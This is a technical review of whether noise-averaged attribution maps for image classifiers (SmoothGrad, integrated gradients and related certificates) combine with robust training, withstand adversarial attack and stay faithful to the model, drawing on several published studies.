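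### Training the network on the noise that averaging uses

The two remedies might also reinforce each other. An ordinary network is trained on few or no images like SmoothGrad's noisy copies and, as Bykov and colleagues noted, misclassifies many of them. Some of the averaged gradients are therefore taken at images the network misclassifies. Noise-based training exposes the network to noisy images, so their gradients may be more like the gradient at the original image. If so, averaging would remove a larger share of the variation in a noise-trained network than in an ordinary one, and the joint effect would be greater than the product of the two separate effects.

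This argument depends on the noise being similar during training and in SmoothGrad. Training on faint noise does little to prepare a network for SmoothGrad's much stronger noise. The blur calculation instead predicts that only the total s² + σ² matters, so matching the two noise levels has no special advantage.

When they introduced SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues compared attribution maps with noise added in training only, in the explanation only, at both stages, and at neither. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST digits and an Inception network for ImageNet photographs. The maps with noise at both stages looked the most coherent, and the team concluded that the two effects seem to be additive.

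A ranking by eye can't show whether the two remedies reinforce each other. In the ripple example, using both gives the best of the four results even though each removes less when the other is present, and reinforcement would produce the same ranking. Each heatmap also has its own colour scale, which hides absolute differences. Visual coherence also doesn't measure how much the map changes when the image changes.

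### The segmentation study

In *Beyond Discriminative Regions*, Maruf, Daw and colleagues (2023) measured part of this comparison. They wanted to outline objects in photographs using a classifier trained only on image-level labels such as "bird". They fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. The first copy used the original images, the second used images with Gaussian noise added, and the third used images with random pixels set to zero.

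Maruf and colleagues turned each gradient map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold, and compared it with hand-drawn outlines for 1,464 images. The score is the mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both outlines divided by the number in at least one, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes. They tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.50 and kept the best one for each method.

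The last two columns of the table add a processing step before the outline. One smooths the map over neighbouring pixels. The other averages it within superpixels, which are patches of similar-looking pixels.

| Fine-tuning and map | No processing | Neighbouring pixels | Superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plain gradient map | 37.7 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary, SmoothGrad | 38.6 | 37.5 | 41.0 |
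| Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad | 45.3 | 44.8 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary, average over random pixel masks | 41.2 | 43.4 | 47.3 |
| Random pixel masks, average over the same kind of masks | 42.4 | 44.9 | 48.9 |
| Ordinary, average over random crops | 44.6 | 46.2 | 50.4 |

Without processing, SmoothGrad raised the ordinary network's score by only 0.9 points, but SmoothGrad on the noise-tuned network scored 45.3, which is 7.6 points above the ordinary network's plain map. Maruf and colleagues attribute this to an additive effect of noise at both stages. Checking that would require the score of the noise-tuned network's plain map, which they don't report. If the effects added exactly, that score would be 44.4. A lower score would mean that averaging and noise-based training reinforce each other. A higher score would mean that they overlap, and if it reached 45.3, averaging would have added nothing to the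 noise-tuned network's score.

The paper describes the noise as similar at both stages, but its appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.15 for fine-tuning and 0.5 for averaging. Maruf and colleagues found that scores fell once the averaging noise exceeded 0.20. If these figures use the same scale, SmoothGrad may have done badly on the ordinary network because the noise was too strong.

They also took the absolute value of each gradient before averaging, which can by itself make the effects of averaging and training interact. For the ripple function, heavy averaging of absolute gradients gives about 1.44 instead of 1, because negative gradients count as positive. Once training has halved the ripple, the gradient is never negative and the same averaging gives 1. Training therefore changes both the value that the averaged map approaches and the size of its fluctuations.

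The random crops are some evidence that averaging works better over inputs like those the network was trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning had already included cropped images, and averaging over crops raised the network's score by 6.9 points with no special training. Averaging over copies with whole patches blanked out lowered it by 2.1. Maruf and colleagues suggest that the network attributed its scores wrongly on patched images because it had never trained on them. But the ordinary network had never trained on random pixel masks either, and averaging over those raised its score by 3.5 points. Fine-tuning on the masks added only another 1.2. On COCO, a harder collection with 80 classes, averaging over crops lowered the unprocessed score from 22.2 to 21.1.

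Smoothing over neighbouring pixels is an alternative to SmoothGrad here rather than a complement. It raised the score of the ordinary network's plain map by 6.3 points with almost no extra computation. Applied after SmoothGrad, it lowered the score on both the ordinary and the noise-tuned networks. With superpixels, the plain map of the ordinary network scored 0.9 points higher than SmoothGrad on the noise-tuned network. Someone who wanted only good outlines therefore needed neither noise-tuning nor SmoothGrad.

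These scores are higher for maps that cover the whole object, even if the network can recognise a bird from its head alone. Noise at both stages raised the share of highlighted pixels that lay on an object from 46 to 55 percent, and coverage of the parts that class activation maps also highlight from 75 to 87 percent. Class activation maps are coarse heatmaps from the network's last convolutional layer that tend to pick out the most distinctive parts. Coverage of the rest of the object hardly changed, at 56 percent. The study doesn't measure whether the maps became more stable under small changes to the image.

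### The brain-imaging study

In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020) compared training and averaging in a setting where they could estimate what a good attribution map should look like. Their networks predicted which task a person was doing from a map of the person's brain activity.

The first experiments used artificial "brains" of 32 × 32 pixels in three classes, each with its own pattern of active squares, and added noise to every image. In one test, the target map for a class was its pattern minus the average of the three patterns. In the other, the map had to show how an image from one class would need to change to belong to another, and the target was the difference between the two patterns. The score in both tests was the correlation between the gradient map and the target.

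All the networks classified every test image correctly. Neither SmoothGrad nor training on random noise raised the correlation significantly in the first test, and training on random noise lowered it in the second. Adversarial training did better than either method in both tests.

The real data came from 965 people in the Human Connectome Project, who performed seven kinds of task. McClure and colleagues estimated the target maps from each person's own activity in the different tasks. The ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly in accuracy (98.4, 98.9 and 98.1 percent). Accuracy is rarely matched this closely in these comparisons. SmoothGrad now gave significantly better maps than the plain gradients of the ordinary and noise-trained networks, but adversarial training still gave the best maps.

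One sentence in the paper may describe combining SmoothGrad with noise-based training, reporting that SmoothGrad raised the correlation "for the CNN trained with and without additive random noise". This could mean that SmoothGrad improved the maps of both networks, or that SmoothGrad on the network trained without noise gave better maps than either network gave without SmoothGrad. The second reading is more likely because the bar chart shows each remedy only by itself. If the first reading is correct, averaging still helps after noise-based training, but we don't know by how much.

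McClure and colleagues gave SmoothGrad an advantage by tuning its noise level for the best correlation on separate validation data. The chosen level was 2.0, twice the standard deviation of the inputs, whereas the adversarial perturbations were only about 0.1 per voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel). A small change in training still improved the maps more than a large amount of averaging. The results don't show whether SmoothGrad would have improved the adversarially trained network's maps further.

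### Averaging on adversarially trained networks

Wang and colleagues tested averaging with and without adversarial training. They attacked the maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 and of one adversarially trained on ImageNet against changes of up to 8 intensity levels. The table gives the results for attacks on the top-scoring pixels, averaged over perturbation sizes as in their earlier results. The ordinary network's first three rows also appeared in the comparison with Uniform Gradient, which averages over uniform instead of Gaussian noise.

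| Measure and training | Gradient map | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k score, ordinary (higher is steadier) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Rank correlation, ordinary (higher is steadier) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Cosine distance, ordinary (lower is steadier) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Shift in centre of mass, ordinary (lower is steadier) | 7.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
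| Top-k score, adversarial | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Rank correlation, adversarial | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Cosine distance, adversarial | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shift in centre of mass, adversarial | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The benefits don't add in absolute terms. SmoothGrad alone lowered the cosine distance by 0.15 and adversarial training alone lowered it by 0.21, so if these reductions added, the distance would be below zero. If the two methods' reduction factors multiplied, the distance would be 0.05. It was 0.07, so the methods overlap more than the two fixes in the ripple example do. Uniform Gradient and adversarial training overlap almost completely in their effect on the centre of mass. Each alone reduced its shift to 1.9, and combining them brought no further improvement.

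By all four measures, integrated gradients were less stable than SmoothGrad on the ordinary network but more stable on the adversarially trained one.

Wang and colleagues also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty, adversarial training or IG-NORM, a penalty designed to stabilise integrated gradients. The next table gives the percentage by which each kind of averaging lowered the cosine distance, compared with the same network's plain map. If the effects of training and averaging multiplied exactly, the percentages in a column would be equal for all networks trained on the same dataset.

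| Dataset and training | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 47% | 18% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 29% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 11% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, curvature penalty | 22% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 15% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, IG-NORM | 0% | 50% |

Integrated gradients brought a larger proportional gain on every specially trained network than on the ordinary one. SmoothGrad showed no consistent pattern. The curvature penalty increased its benefit and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased it slightly, but IG-NORM and adversarial training on ImageNet reduced it.

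SmoothGrad could make results worse for the IG-NORM network. Wang and colleagues also used an attack that steers the map towards a chosen target while keeping the network's outputs close to the originals. Under this attack, SmoothGrad more than doubled the cosine distance for the IG-NORM network, and lowered the top-k score from 0.85 to 0.72 and the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.93.

The strength of the noise may explain this. IG-NORM trained the network to have stable maps for changes of up to 8 intensity levels, but SmoothGrad's noise had a standard deviation of about 25 levels for an image that uses the full pixel range, so the noisy copies lay well outside the range used in training. Uniform Gradient changed each pixel by no more than 4 levels, and its cosine distance and rank correlation stayed close to those of the plain map. ImageNet had a similar mismatch, with adversarial training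 covering 8 levels and SmoothGrad's noise at about 51. Training on Gaussian noise as strong as SmoothGrad's would avoid the mismatch, so these results may understate what noise-based training and SmoothGrad can do together.

Sampling error from fresh noise draws is another possible explanation. The error is negligible when an attack changes the map a lot, but it can dominate when training has made the plain map barely change under attack. Stronger noise also increases the error. Wang and colleagues' results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

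The networks also differ in accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 training images, it was 81.2 percent with the curvature penalty, 82.9 percent with adversarial training and only 49.5 percent with IG-NORM. A network may have stable maps simply because it has learned little.

### Evidence from learning rates, and untested combinations

Mehrpanah and colleagues don't mention SmoothGrad in their tests of a high learning rate, but they did test integrated gradients, which became less stable on CIFAR-10 while plain gradient maps became more stable. Anyone already using integrated gradients would have been better off without the high learning rate. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with adversarial training and both penalties, so path integration combines better with some training methods than with others.

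They also report that the robustness of smoothed maps usually correlates with that of the corresponding plain maps. This suggests that a training method that stabilises the plain map will often stabilise the averaged one too, but the correlation doesn't show how much averaging still contributes after training. In the ripple example, training halves the swing of both maps, so the correlation is perfect, but averaging removes only half as much swing as it did before training.

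None of these studies tests noise-based training together with expected gradients or with an average over several integration paths. The argument about familiar inputs implies that noise-based training should reinforce expected gradients less than it reinforces SmoothGrad, because expected gradients sample mixtures of two photographs, and Gaussian noise doesn't prepare a network for those. Mixup might prepare it, since it trains the network on weighted averages of two images, with labels averaged in the same proportions. Mehrpanah and colleagues used mixup for all their networks, so their results can't show what it contributes.

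It is also unclear how noise-based training combines with averaging over separately trained networks. If it led different runs to more similar solutions, users would need fewer networks. For example, if it raised the signal-to-noise ratio of a single network's gradient map from Woerl and colleagues' 0.59 to 1, the average maps of different groups would reach a similarity of 0.9 with nine networks per group instead of 26. This calculation only illustrates the possible saving, since Woerl and colleagues didn't train on noisy inputs.

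### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would measure each remedy alone, both together and neither, using networks of similar accuracy. One possible design is as follows:

1. Train ten networks without noise, ten with noise of 10 percent of the pixel range and ten with 20 percent. Use the same architecture, data and number of training steps, but a new random seed for every network.
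2. Adjust the training settings until average validation accuracy differs by less than one percentage point between the groups.
3. For each network, compute the plain gradient map, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients from one baseline, expected gradients and an average over several paths. Allow 50 gradient computations for each averaged map. Also smooth the plain map over neighbouring pixels, which needs no further gradients.
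4. Perturb a fixed set of test images, scale every map to length 1, and measure how far each map moves. Repeat this with attacks designed separately for each combination of network and map.

Mehrpanah and colleagues object to matching test accuracy across learning rates, because the learning rate itself affects how well a network generalises. They match training loss instead. Matching accuracy is more useful to someone choosing a network to deploy, but the experiment could report both comparisons. Noise-based training takes about as much compute per step as ordinary training, so the number of steps is a fair measure of training compute. The plain map uses only one gradient, so comparing it with the averaged maps has to account for the extra compute they need.

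The test for interaction compares four distances. Let D₀ be the average distance that the plain map of an ordinary network moves, D_A the distance with averaging alone, D_T with noise-based training alone, and D_AT with both. Then compute

I = ln(D_AT × D₀ / (D_A × D_T))

If the factors multiply, I is 0, as in the ripple example. A negative I means the remedies reinforce each other, and a positive I means they overlap. Using Wang and colleagues' cosine distances for adversarial training on ImageNet, I is about 0.30 for SmoothGrad and −0.34 for integrated gradients. Each value comes from only one network of each kind, so we can't tell how much it would vary with another training run.

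The experiment should treat each network as one observation, however many images it uses. Maps from the same network share the random effects of its training, which averaging over more images doesn't remove. If the effect of averaging on ln D varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten networks in each group would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±0.09 around I. That is narrow enough to detect an interaction of the size that Wang and colleagues' figures suggest.

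Varying SmoothGrad's noise as well would distinguish the explanations. If both remedies blur the same function, training with 10 percent noise and then applying SmoothGrad with 10 percent noise should give about the same map as applying SmoothGrad with 14 percent noise to a network trained without noise. If the network's familiarity with noise matters, SmoothGrad should work best when its noise is close to the training noise. Computing each map twice on the same unperturbed image would measure the sampling error, which could otherwise be mistaken for an overlap between the two remedies.

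## Whether averaged maps withstand attack and still describe the model

Several papers present averaging as a defence against attacks on attribution maps. Such a defence must work even when the attacker knows about it, and it must not make the map stable by removing the information the map was supposed to show.

### Random perturbations miss the worst case

Many of the stability figures for averaged maps come from tests with random perturbations. Bykov and colleagues took the largest change over 10 perturbations per image, and Myana and colleagues used 50. An attacker searches for the most damaging perturbation, which random samples are very unlikely to include.

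Suppose the map is sensitive to only one direction in the space of images. A perturbation of length δ in that direction moves the map by λδ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. A random perturbation of the same length spreads over all 150,528 directions of a 224 × 224 colour image, so its component along the sensitive direction is typically δ/388. The most damaging of 50 random perturbations would move the map about 0.6 percent as far as the worst-case perturbation. Finding one that moves it 10 percent as far would take more than 10³⁰⁰ random attempts. Wang and colleagues also object that random sampling may not find adversarial examples in a space as large as ImageNet's.

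### Attacking the average itself

Averaging doesn't prevent a search, because an average of differentiable maps is itself differentiable. An attacker who knows the network and the averaging method can proceed as follows:

1. Replace the ReLU units with a smooth approximation, so that the map has useful derivatives with respect to the image.
2. Draw noise, compute the averaged map, and measure its distance from the original map.
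3. Differentiate this distance with respect to the image, and change the image slightly so that the distance grows.
4. Pull the image back within the permitted perturbation size, check that the prediction is the same, and repeat with fresh noise.

With 50 noisy copies, each attack step takes about 50 times as much computation as a step against the plain gradient map. Keeping the noise vectors secret gives little protection, because an attacker who draws fresh noise at each step distorts the expected map. The defender's average approximates that map whatever noise the defender draws.

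Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, ran such an attack on CIFAR-10. They averaged maps over 300 noisy copies, drawing the noise uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5. For an ordinary network, averaging raised the top-k intersection between original and attacked maps from 0.345 to 0.385 for gradient maps, and from 0.474 to 0.530 for integrated gradients. Even with averaging, the attack displaced more than 60 percent of the top pixels in the gradient maps. On two of three networks trained for robustness, averaging slightly lowered the intersection.

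The noise was weak, which may explain the small benefit. A point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r in n dimensions has a standard deviation of about r/√n in each coordinate. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, that is 0.009, or 2.3 intensity levels out of 255.

### Attacks that transfer from one map to another

An attacker can also avoid the extra cost by attacking the plain gradient map and hoping that the averaged map changes too. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50. They searched for perturbations that moved the gradient map's centre of mass, then computed the other maps for the same perturbed images. These are their results, averaged over perturbation sizes from 2 to 16 levels:

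| Measure | Gradient map (the target) | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k score (higher is steadier) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Rank correlation (higher is steadier) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Cosine distance (lower is steadier) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Shift in centre of mass (lower is steadier) | 8.1 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Measured by cosine distance, the attack retained 78 percent of its effect when transferred to integrated gradients and a little under half when transferred to the two noise averages. Wang and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces the risk from transferred attacks.

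However, their direct attacks on the top pixels of each map did hardly any better than the transferred perturbations, with cosine distances within about 0.01 of each other. The two experiments used different attack goals and different numbers of images, so the match may be partly coincidental. But an attacker with full access to the averaged map could start from the transferred perturbation and improve on it. The similar results therefore suggest that the 50 search steps used in every attack did not find the worst case for the averaged maps, and that the measured distances are only a lower limit on how much an attacker can change them.

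### Averaging over explanation methods

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, average heatmaps from different explanation methods instead of from noisy inputs. They scale each heatmap so that its scores add up to 1, then take the mean. The methods include gradient maps, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the layers by fixed rules.

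The attacker knows the network's weights and can change the image but not the network. The attacker tries to make the map resemble another photograph's map without visibly changing the image. One version of the attacker doesn't know which method the defender uses, and another knows the exact mixture.

Attacks on guided backpropagation mostly failed to transfer to LRP in a test on 100 images, so defenders gain some protection by keeping their attribution method secret. By contrast, attacks on gradient maps transfer easily to integrated gradients, perhaps because integrated gradients are built from the same gradients.

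Rieger and Hansen measured how much closer an attacker who knows the mixture brought each map to its target. A score of 0 means the attack brought the map no closer.

| Map under attack | Rise in correlation with the target | Rise in overlap of the top 10 percent of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
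| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The average was harder to steer than any single method, but a rise of 0.54 in correlation is still a substantial success for the attacker. The scores also measure only movement towards the target, so a map that lost its original pattern without acquiring the target's would count as a successful defence. Rieger and Hansen took their attack settings from earlier work on single methods, so an attack tuned to the average might do better.

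They also argue mathematically that averaging improves accuracy. If a true map existed, the squared error of the average would equal the mean squared error of the methods minus the variance between them. The average's squared error therefore can't exceed the methods' mean squared error, but it can exceed that of the best method. If the true score is 0 and three methods give 0, 0 and 3, their mean squared error is 3 and the average has a squared error of 1, but two of the methods have no error. The methods also measure different things. A gradient map gives the effect of a small change, while LRP divides up the score, so there is no single true map for both to estimate.

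Rieger and Hansen's paper is motivated by the threat of "fairwashing", in which a company hides the discriminatory features its model uses. Such a company trains its own network, so it can change the weights as well as the image. Rieger and Hansen exclude attacks that change the weights, and note that in earlier work by Heo and colleagues, such attacks affected all the explanation methods considered.

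### A guarantee for uniformly smoothed maps

If an attack fails to change a map, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the map by more than a stated amount.

Wang and Kong propose a certificate for the average h(x) of a map over noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. They assume that the original map is never longer than some M, and make no assumption about the network's second derivatives. If the input changes by at most ε, they claim that the cosine similarity between the old and new averages is at least

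‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + A²), with A = M × V_U/V_S

V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that lies in only one of the two balls around the original and perturbed inputs. The region the balls share contributes equally to both averages, so only the rest can make them differ, and the distance between them is at most A.

That limit on the distance is correct, but the cosine formula does not follow from it. The formula gives the angle for a displacement of length A at right angles to h(x). A displacement that also shortens the map can turn it further. If A is less than ‖h(x)‖, the correct lower limit is

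√(1 − A²/‖h(x)‖²)

and if A is larger, the new map can point in any direction.

The function |x|, for which M = 1, is a counterexample to the published formula. With r = 1, the averaged gradient is 0.1 at x = 0.1 and −0.1 at x = −0.1, so the cosine similarity is −1. The two averaging intervals, each of length 2, have unshared parts totalling 0.4 in length, so A = 0.2. According to the formula, the similarity should then be at least 0.45.

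For perturbations of length 0.5, the claimed minimum similarity for an ordinary MNIST network rises from 0.30 to 0.51 as r grows from 0.5 to 3.5. On ImageNet it rises only from 0.26 to 0.30. Every value in the paper is below 0.707, which means that A exceeds ‖h(x)‖ and an image with any of these values has no guarantee. Wang and Kong checked 200,000 attacked images for each setting and found none that broke the claimed limit, but this is evidence about their attack and does not prove the limit.

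High dimension is a separate obstacle. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart have almost no volume in common. A is then 2M, a bound that holds for any two maps of length at most M. Even if the gradients in the ball didn't cancel at all, the corrected guarantee would require a radius of at least 144. That radius corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.37 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is stronger than SmoothGrad usually uses.

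### Certificates for the top pixels

Robustness certificates are easier to obtain if each noisy map is reduced to zeros and ones before averaging. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad, which sets the top pixels of each noisy gradient map to one and the rest to zero. It gave useful certificates on ImageNet, whereas scaled and squared versions of SmoothGrad gave vacuous ones.

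A general result about Gaussian averages explains the advantage. If a quantity between 0 and 1 has the average p, a perturbation of length δ can lower that average no further than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It can likewise raise the average no higher than the same expression with a plus sign. Take δ = σ/2. A pixel that is in the top group for 90 percent of the noisy copies can fall to 78 percent, and one that is there for 5 percent can rise to 13 percent, so the two cannot change places. In a map with graded scores, most averages are close together. If two pixels average 0.08 and 0.03, the first can fall to 0.03 and the second can rise to 0.08, so their order is not guaranteed.

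Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, use this idea to certify each pixel separately, for any attribution method. They compute the maps of 100 noisy copies and label the top K percent of pixels in each as important. A pixel gets a certificate if, with high statistical confidence, one of its two labels has a probability above 0.75. Otherwise the method abstains. The pixel's majority label then cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

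σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10

This worst-case guarantee covers only very small perturbations. A change of 8 levels in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image is about 120 times as long as the largest perturbation covered. Covering it with the same threshold would require noise with a standard deviation of 18 times the full pixel range.

The tests covered 12 attribution methods and mainly used 100 confidently classified ImageNet photographs. At the input layer of a ResNet-18, almost no pixels were certified for gradient maps and integrated gradients. RISE, which averages over randomly masked copies of the image, did best at that layer, followed by LRP.

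The share of certified pixels can also be misleading when K is small. If a method returns new random scores every time and K = 10, each pixel is outside the top group 90 percent of the time, so with enough samples every pixel is certified as unimportant. Only the number of pixels certified as important distinguishes this useless method from a good one.

### Certificates about the prediction

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, certify the stability of explanations that consist of a set of selected features. They call an explanation stable if the network's prediction from those features alone stays the same when other features are added. The certificate does not guarantee that the explainer would select the same features for a slightly different image.

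To obtain it, they change the predictor. Multiplicative smoothing keeps each feature with probability λ, sets the others to zero, and averages the class probabilities over many such masks. Adding one more feature to the explanation makes a difference only when the mask keeps that feature, so it changes each averaged probability by at most λ. If the top class leads the next by a margin g, the prediction therefore survives the addition of up to

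g / (2λ)

features. Their images consist of 64 patches. With λ = 1/8 and a margin of 0.8, the formula gives 3.2, so the prediction is safe for any 3 additional patches. Even a margin of 1 would cover only 4 of the 64.

They choose the masks so that 64 evaluations give the exact average, which avoids the sampling error of SmoothGrad. But accuracy falls as the smoothing gets stronger, especially for a ResNet50. Under empirical attacks, the predictions often stayed the same when up to half the image was added, so the guarantee is much weaker than the actual stability.

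In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out that such certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier. They instead estimate how often the original classifier keeps its prediction when features are added at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If none of 29 random additions changes the prediction, we can conclude with the same confidence that at most 10 percent of all such additions would change it.

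This is practical, but no longer a worst-case guarantee, because an attacker needs only one of the remaining 10 percent. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) also gives up the worst-case guarantee, in this case for attribution maps. It samples inputs near the original and measures how fast a smoothed map changes between them. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set a limit that this rate rarely exceeds for new inputs sampled the same way. An attacker chooses a perturbation instead of sampling it this way, so the rate can exceed the limit.

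### Stable maps that carry no information

No attack could change an attribution map that is the same for every image, so such a map would qualify for any certificate. Xue and colleagues note that, in their method, an explanation that selects every feature is likewise always stable, because there are no features left to add.

Anani and colleagues computed maps with gradients and guided backpropagation at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18. These two methods had the highest share of certified pixels at that layer, but their maps had almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. To test whether the maps were informative, the researchers put four photographs from different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measured how many of the certified top pixels fell on the photograph of the class being explained. Maps from both methods did no better than chance.

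Anani and colleagues also ran a deletion test, setting the certified top pixels to zero. The grid-like maps did well, although they hadn't located anything. The researchers suggest that deleting pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the network regardless of what the pixels show, so a map can score well on this test because of its pattern alone.

The model-randomisation test in Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map looks the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. Wang and colleagues cite this work as their reason for leaving guided backpropagation out of their experiments, since its maps may not depend on the model. Rieger and Hansen's mixture gives guided backpropagation a third of the weight.

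In theory, SmoothGrad should pass, because the gradient of the blurred network changes with the weights. Multiplying the gradients by the input makes the test harder to pass. If half of an image is black, the trained and randomised networks' maps both have all their top pixels in the other half, so they share about twice as many top pixels as unrelated maps would.

Passing the test is a low standard anyway, because it can't show whether the blurred network's gradient describes the network that made the prediction.

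### What the faithfulness scores show

The evidence that averaging makes maps more faithful is thin. In Wang and Kong's grid test on 5,000 ImageNet examples, integrated gradients scored 0.402 without smoothing, 0.409 when smoothed with uniform noise and 0.411 when smoothed with Gaussian noise. These differences are small, and the uniform noise may have been too weak to matter. If its radius was the 0.35 they used for their example images, it changed a typical pixel value by less than a quarter of an intensity level.

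SmoothGrad also barely improved gradient maps in Bykov and colleagues' masking test. It made integrated gradients much worse at locating disease in Kapishnikov and colleagues' retinal photographs, perhaps because heavy averaging removes small signs of disease along with the noise.

Retraining avoids the problem that masked images look unnatural. The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network, and measures how much accuracy falls. But this tests whether the pixels carry information that no other pixels supply. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example and the deployed network uses only x₁. A faithful map ranks x₁ first, but the test would reject that map, because the new network can use x₂ instead and lose no accuracy when x₁ is removed.

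### Whether the average describes a more useful scale

A supporter of averaging can reply that the plain gradient is faithful to the wrong thing. It gives the effect of an infinitely small change, but the smallest possible change to an ordinary digital image is one intensity level, and people usually care about much larger ones. The function x + 0.1 × sin(20x) illustrates this. At x = 0 its gradient is 3, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives 1.27. Multiplying each by the size of a change predicts its effect:

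| Change in x | Actual change in the function | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.191 | 0.300 | 0.127 |
| 0.3 | 0.272 | 0.900 | 0.381 |

The gradient is accurate for the smallest change, and SmoothGrad is more accurate for the other two. More precisely, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues' least-squares result shows that no linear map predicts the effect of SmoothGrad's noise with a smaller mean squared error than SmoothGrad does.

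Averaging can also reveal a dependence that the gradient misses. Suppose a network's score jumps by 1 as one pixel rises from 0.50 to 0.51 but doesn't otherwise depend on that pixel, and every other pixel has a gradient of 1. In an image where the first pixel is at 0.60, its gradient is 0, so the plain gradient map ranks it last. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives it a value of 1.8 and ranks it first, so the averaged map would be more useful to an auditor looking for such a threshold.

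The reply's weakness is its choice of scale. A map can predict the network's average response to SmoothGrad's strong noise very well but predict its response to ordinary camera noise or a small change in lighting poorly. Averaging also hides reversals between nearly identical photographs, which an auditor may need to know about.

Prediction tests could decide between the two views. An experimenter would alter a deployed network's test photographs in ways that occur in practice, such as sensor noise, compression, changes of lighting and edits to one region. For each alteration d, the map predicts that the score will change by Σ Aᵢdᵢ, where Aᵢ is the gradient or averaged gradient at pixel i, and the experimenter compares this with the actual change. The alterations must not come from SmoothGrad's own noise distribution, because the averaged map is constructed to predict better there. If the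 averaged map predicts better for alterations small enough that the network still classifies the photographs correctly, it describes the model at a useful scale. If it predicts better only for alterations large enough to break the network's predictions, averaging has made the map more stable but less faithful to the model.
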